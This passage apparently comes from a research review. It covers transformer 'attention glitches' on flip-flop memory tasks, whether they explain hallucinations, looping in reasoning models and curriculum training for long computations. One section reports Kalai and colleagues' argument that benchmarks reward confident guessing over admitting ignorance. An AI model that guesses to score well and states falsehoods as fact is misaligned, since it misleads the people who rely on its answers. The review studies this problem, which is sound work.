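PaTH is clearly better here, since its rivals' error rates on sparse sequences are close to the 50 percent that guessing would give. But the rivals also fail on ordinary sequences, which the 19-million-parameter baseline handled perfectly. The comparison shows that one PaTH layer can do what one ordinary layer of this size did not learn to do. It is weaker evidence about rare errors in larger models that seem to have mastered the task. PaTH also has a theoretical advantage, because one layer can solve a problem as hard as any in NC1, which an ordinary transformer of fixed depth cannot do unless TC0 = NC1.

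In *TRA*, Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) ran a test closer to the original, using four-layer models. Their method discards every position whose score falls below a threshold, then measures distance by counting only the positions that remain. At a read, the model can thus discard the ignored symbols and find the nearest write, whether it is 5 or 500 symbols away. The model scored 100 percent on all three test sets with each of four seeds. They believe it is the first transformer to solve the benchmark completely.

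They also trained eight other kinds of transformer, which independently confirmed the 2023 result. All eight scored 100 percent on ordinary sequences, but each fell short on at least one of the other sets. RoPE got 72.8 percent of sparse sequences right and the Forgetting Transformer got 93.4 percent. The method from *Contextual Position Encoding* (2024), which also lets content determine how positions are counted, got 95.1 percent. A model with no position encoding got 99.97 percent of the sparse sequences right but only 0.15 percent of the dense ones. A sequence counts as wrong if any read in it is wrong, so these scores are lower than accuracy per read would be. A dense sequence has 115 reads, so a model that got 99 percent of reads right would get only about 31 percent of dense sequences right.

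Four seeds are also few for a problem whose results vary so much between runs. A method that succeeded in only 80 percent of runs would still have a 41 percent chance of succeeding in all four. On Opper and colleagues' own harder task, with sequences up to ten times as long as in training, their model scored between 95.6 and 100 percent, depending on the instruction.

Yuxuan Liu's *First Passage Attention* (2026) tested another design that lets a later symbol cancel a recent one without weakening older ones. A run passed if its error rate on FFLM sequences of 256 symbols was 1 percent or less, a far looser standard than the 2023 one. All 15 runs of a one-layer model with this design passed, as did all 15 runs of the Forgetting Transformer and of an LSTM, but no run of softmax attention with RoPE did. The Forgetting Transformer had an 8.3 percent error rate in the PaTH experiments, though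 Liu used sequences half as long and added RoPE to the model.

The same experiments show why replacing transformers with LSTMs isn't a simple fix. The results were reversed on a task that required looking up values from 16 stored pairs, where softmax attention passed in all 15 runs and the LSTM passed in none. Yuxuan Liu's design also failed in all 15, but a version without the new mechanism in its first layer passed every time.

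Hybrid models mix attention layers with recurrent ones and are meant to have both abilities. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) compares transformers, recurrent networks and hybrids on state tracking, on recall and on a task that needs both. These tasks closely resemble FFLM, but they don't provide a glitch rate comparable with the others. The paper's largest model has 7 billion parameters and uses recurrent layers in place of the attention layers that covered only nearby text. It outperformed Olmo 3, a largely comparable transformer, on standard evaluations.

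## Whether these errors explain hallucinations and unreliable reasoning

If an email thread moves a meeting from Tuesday to Thursday but a language model's summary says Tuesday, the summary contains a closed-domain hallucination. This is output that contradicts the text supplied to the model or invents information not in it, whether or not the output is true in the world. The error looks much like a flip-flop read that returns an old write. In 2023 Liu and colleagues proposed that attention glitches cause some of these hallucinations. As far as they knew, nobody had previously traced hallucinations to a systematic flaw in the transformer's design.

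The hypothesis has three premises: language models contain internal circuits that act like flip-flops, these circuits sometimes retrieve the wrong item, and such failures cause a non-negligible share of the errors people see in practice. Liu and colleagues left testing these premises to future work, calling confirmation or refutation "far outside the scope of this paper". They had no control over the training data of real language models. It was also unclear which part of a network to test, since even their own small models often spread a lookup over many positions and heads.

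They limited the claim to errors about the supplied text. False statements about the world, such as a wrong birthday, may be unrelated to glitches.

### Addition and the light switch

The original evidence from real models is now mainly of historical interest. In May 2023 GPT-4 correctly added 84,935,834 and 23,572,898. The two numbers had probably never appeared together in its training data, so the network must have contained some procedure for addition, which requires carrying. This supports the first premise only indirectly, because Liu and colleagues did not look for the circuit.

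GPT-4 failed on two longer sums.

| Sum | GPT-4's answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 9991999919909993 + 6109199190990097 | 16101199100890090 | 16101199110900090 |
| 5101611078665398 + 8969499832688802 | 14071110911354196 | 14071110911354200 |

The first wrong answer is exactly what long addition gives if the carries into the fifth and eighth columns from the right are dropped. The second is too small by 4, which needs another explanation because a missing or extra carry always changes the total by a multiple of 10. Liu and colleagues picked these sums by hand to make the models fail, and concluded only that the models' addition was not robust. They could not rule out that a better prompt would have fixed the problem.

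Liu and colleagues also put the flip-flop task into English. "Alice turns the light on" and "Alice turns the light off" served as the write instructions, and sentences about Bob eating a banana or an apple served as the symbols to ignore. After one worked example, the model had to complete "The light is turned". They tried five models, from GPT-2 to the 20-billion-parameter GPT-NeoX, on 500 sequences at each length. Larger models generally did better, but every model got worse as the sequences grew longer.

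That result is consistent with the second premise but doesn't establish it. The models had to work out the task from one example, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this can cause failures unrelated to glitches.

February 2025 slides by Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored about 50 percent on flip-flop prompts, no better than guessing, while o1, an early reasoning model, scored about 90 percent. Each figure comes from only ten trials, and nine successes in ten are consistent with a true rate anywhere from 56 percent to almost 100.

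### A test inside later models

*Banishing LLM Hallucinations Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2024) lists attention glitches among several possible causes of hallucination, but according to the paper, these causes are not enough to explain its own experimental results. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), Karim, Sheaib and colleagues came closer to testing the link by examining what happens inside models when they fail to report a value stated in their prompt. They were not testing the 2023 hypothesis itself, but their task resembles the situation it describes.

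In one version of the task, the prompt sets KEY1 to "apple", adds hundreds of tokens of filler, sets KEY2 to "banana" and adds more filler, and the model must then give the value of KEY1. In another, the prompt gives the same key three values in turn, and the model must give the first. The answer is one of about 50 words, so guessing succeeds about 2 percent of the time. Most of the models had 2 or 3 billion parameters.

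With 256 tokens of filler, Gemma-2-2B got 99.5 percent of the two-key questions right, while Qwen2.5-3B got at most a fifth. Karim and colleagues trained a simple classifier to recover the right word from Qwen's final internal state when Qwen had answered with the wrong one. The classifier succeeded in 74 percent of those cases. At 512 tokens this fell to 39 percent, still far above chance.

They then copied internal values from successful runs into failed ones, one component at a time. Late attention layers tended to restore the right answer, while the late position-by-position networks tended to corrupt it. So in these models, attention often seems to have retrieved the right item before a later part of the network lost it.

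These errors fit Liu and colleagues' broad definition of a glitch, which covers any failed retrieval by an attention-based network. But both mechanisms they proposed are faults in attention itself. The errors were also far from sporadic, since Qwen got every two-key question wrong at 1,024 tokens.

Restating the correct values every 128 tokens raised Qwen's score at that distance from 0 to 399 out of 400. So distance mattered, but this fix requires knowing in advance which facts the model will need. Karim and colleagues do not claim that the same mechanisms explain failures on ordinary documents.

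### Training statistics and the reward for guessing

The third premise concerns how many hallucinations glitches cause, but a broader account offers another explanation for the same errors. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations begin as ordinary statistical errors and persist because most tests reward guessing. Their argument does not depend on transformers or next-word prediction.

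They start from a simpler task, deciding whether a given statement is valid. Half the examples are valid statements from the training distribution and half are random errors. A language model can serve as a classifier for this task if it accepts every statement to which it gives more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that

err ≥ 2 × err_class − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's own output that is wrong and err_class is its error rate as a classifier. |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous statements, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is at the chosen threshold. If valid statements are few compared with errors and the model is well calibrated, the last two terms are small. A model that can't tell true statements from false ones will then produce false ones.

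Birthdays show the effect clearly, because no pattern predicts them. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training data appear there exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has had only its initial training to get at least about 20 percent of birthday questions wrong. Saying "I don't know" would avoid the errors, but later training and testing discourage it. On a test that gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, a guess with a 30 percent chance of being right earns 0.3 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. With a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the same guess would lose 0.4 points on average. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine graded answers only as right or wrong and gave no credit for abstaining.

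The two accounts don't compete to explain errors about facts in the world, because Liu and colleagues excluded those errors from theirs. The reward for guessing doesn't explain the errors on the one-bit memory task. The prompt determines every answer, so a model has no reason to be uncertain, and an LSTM trained on the same kind of data made no errors.

The two accounts overlap on errors that contradict the prompt. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. They attribute this to a "poor model", meaning either that the design can't represent the right rule or that training hasn't found it. The flip-flop errors are clearly the second kind, because a two-layer transformer can do the task perfectly. For errors that contradict the prompt, the glitch hypothesis is best seen as a more specific version of their account, because it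 concerns a particular computation that transformers learn badly.

The practical predictions still differ. Better grading should make models admit ignorance of obscure birthdays more often. It would do less for a model that retrieves Tuesday instead of Thursday as the day of a meeting, because that model may show no sign of doubt. Changing the form of attention should reduce errors about the meeting but not about birthdays. Comparing large models that differ only in their attention, with the two kinds of error scored separately, would therefore be informative. The small-scale comparisons on flip-flop tasks can't settle what share of real hallucinations glitches cause.

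### Whether writing out the steps solves the problem

One objection is that current models don't have to do long computations in one pass. A reasoning model can write down the carry, or spell out a word and count the letters as it goes. Scratchpads made the parity networks perfectly accurate on the unusual inputs tested, and Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing, counts letters reliably.

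Liu and colleagues accept that chain of thought works well on long synthetic tasks, but reply that a single written step can still contain a glitch. For instance, to write "carry the 1", a model has to find the right two digits and the previous carry.

Karim and colleagues describe a model that failed at the last step. It counted the Rs in "strawberry" letter by letter and kept a correct running count, but when the written trace was long, it answered 6 or 8 instead of 3, apparently because it reported a different count that appeared in the trace. Writing out steps shortens many retrievals, but it also adds text from which the model must later retrieve the right item.

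### Why reasoning models loop

Long chains of thought can also fail because the model repeats the same text over and over, a problem that has little to do with memory. Pipis, Garg and colleagues, including Krishnamurthy, studied this in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025). They counted an answer as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times.

Looping depends on temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses each token. At temperature zero, the model always chooses the most probable token. At this setting, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30 percent of its answers to problems from a high-school mathematics contest, while QwQ-32B, the larger teacher model whose answers it had learned from, looped in 4 percent. A student that had copied its teacher perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues infer that imperfect learning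 is a key cause. The student also looped more often on hard problems (51 percent) than on easy ones (13 percent).

They offer two explanations. Suppose that at some point the teacher makes progress with probability 0.7 and goes back to the start with probability p = 0.3. Going back is easy to learn. Making progress is hard, because the student can't tell which of n = 5 possible steps is the right one. Training then leads it to divide the 0.7 evenly, which gives each step

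(1 − p)/n = 0.7/5 = 0.14

while going back keeps its 0.3. At temperature zero the teacher would always move forward and the student always goes back. With these numbers, three indistinguishable steps would be enough to cause the loop, since 0.7/3 is about 0.23.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this with an 85-million-parameter transformer that had to navigate a small graph with five branches, only one of which led to the goal. At temperature zero it reached the goal 5.5 percent of the time, worse than the 20 percent expected from picking a branch at random, because it kept returning to the start. Raising the temperature broke most of the loops, but the model still hadn't learned which branch was right. When the training examples included some wrong turns, a model at temperature 1 succeeded 72 percent of the time, and its answers were 2.7 times as long as a perfect learner's.

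Their other explanation is that errors persist over time. In a second experiment, all five branches were equally good choices at each visit, so each should have had a probability of 0.2. The trained model gave some branches slightly more, and it tended to favor the same ones when it returned. Its top choice stayed the same on 80 percent of consecutive visits, and its second choice on 60 percent. At temperature zero the model never took its second choice, so the persistence can't come only from copying its own earlier moves.

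The model reached the goal 44 percent of the time at temperature zero and about 99 percent at higher temperatures. Training it on examples that favored unvisited branches removed the loops entirely. (These are corrected figures. The group retrained its graph models after finding a data-padding bug, and the main conclusions did not change.)

Neither explanation involves retrieving the wrong item. The argument about hard steps would apply to any model trained this way, including a recurrent one. The persistent errors may be more specific to transformers, though the main experiments test no other architecture. In both looping and glitches, small departures from the training distribution can have large effects when a model makes many decisions in a row. Randomness helps with loops because it lets a model try something else, but that doesn't help when the model needs to retrieve the one right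 answer to a question.

### Building long computations from short ones

Krishnamurthy and his colleagues returned to automata in June 2026, this time as a model of chain of thought. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies how a model that can solve only short problems might learn to solve long ones. Each state of the automaton stands for a written step, and the aim is to predict the state after T steps.

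Suppose a model gets through a block of 10 steps correctly 80 percent of the time. If blocks succeed independently, it will complete 100 steps about 11 percent of the time and 1,000 steps about twice in 10 billion attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning at full length would have almost no successes to learn from. The model has good coverage at the short length, meaning that it gives correct answers a reasonable probability, but almost none at the full length.

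Rajaraman and colleagues instead cut the long problem into short blocks, train on those, and join the results by using the end state of each block as the start of the next. If there are L blocks and the short model's error rate per block is at most 1/(4L), the joined model is wrong at most a quarter of the time. Reaching such low error rates directly would cancel the benefit of training on short blocks, so the method trains several models, each trained with a focus on cases the earlier ones got wrong, and takes a vote. It then repeats the process at longer lengths.

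They prove that this works when a verifier can check proposed states, including intermediate ones. The original model then needs coverage only at the block length, and the work required no longer grows exponentially with the number of blocks. In another setting, where the learner can ask for the correct state at any step, the number of requests grows more slowly than any power of T, while standard methods need a number proportional to T.

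The theory assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and input. As the paper notes, this excludes transformers that attend to the whole history, and that kind of attention is the feature that matters most for glitches. A state can be a block of tokens, so the theory does allow a fixed attention window, but a model limited to its current state can't retrieve an outdated fact from far back in the text. The theorem supports training on short, checkable pieces but doesn't guarantee that an ordinary transformer will join them reliably.

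### Limits and reliability in 2026

The proofs that AI systems produced in late 2026 are hard to reconcile with a strong reading of the hypothesis, in which glitches limit what transformers can do because long reasoning will eventually hit an error. For example, the AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP in November came with a version that a computer could check line by line, and one false step would have made the check fail.

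However, such a system does not need to be right the first time. In the earlier example, rare retrieval errors spoiled a long computation 63 percent of the time. If a checker rejects failed attempts and errors are independent, there is a 99 percent chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A finished proof also does not show the failed attempts. The proofs are therefore strong evidence against a ceiling on systems that can write, check and retry, but we can infer little from them about how often a single pass goes wrong.

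A weaker reading is that models that look nearly perfect still fail. For example, in experiments by Karim and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B got 99.5 percent of the two-key questions right, but only 80 percent at the same filler length when asked for the first of three values. But this is a small model on an artificial task, so the result doesn't show how often the best models of 2026 fail.

More recently, *HumanSightBench* (2026) found consistent weaknesses in models tested on 2,876 image questions that people can answer easily. These errors may well have a different cause, because a model that never extracts the right detail from a picture has nothing correct to retrieve.
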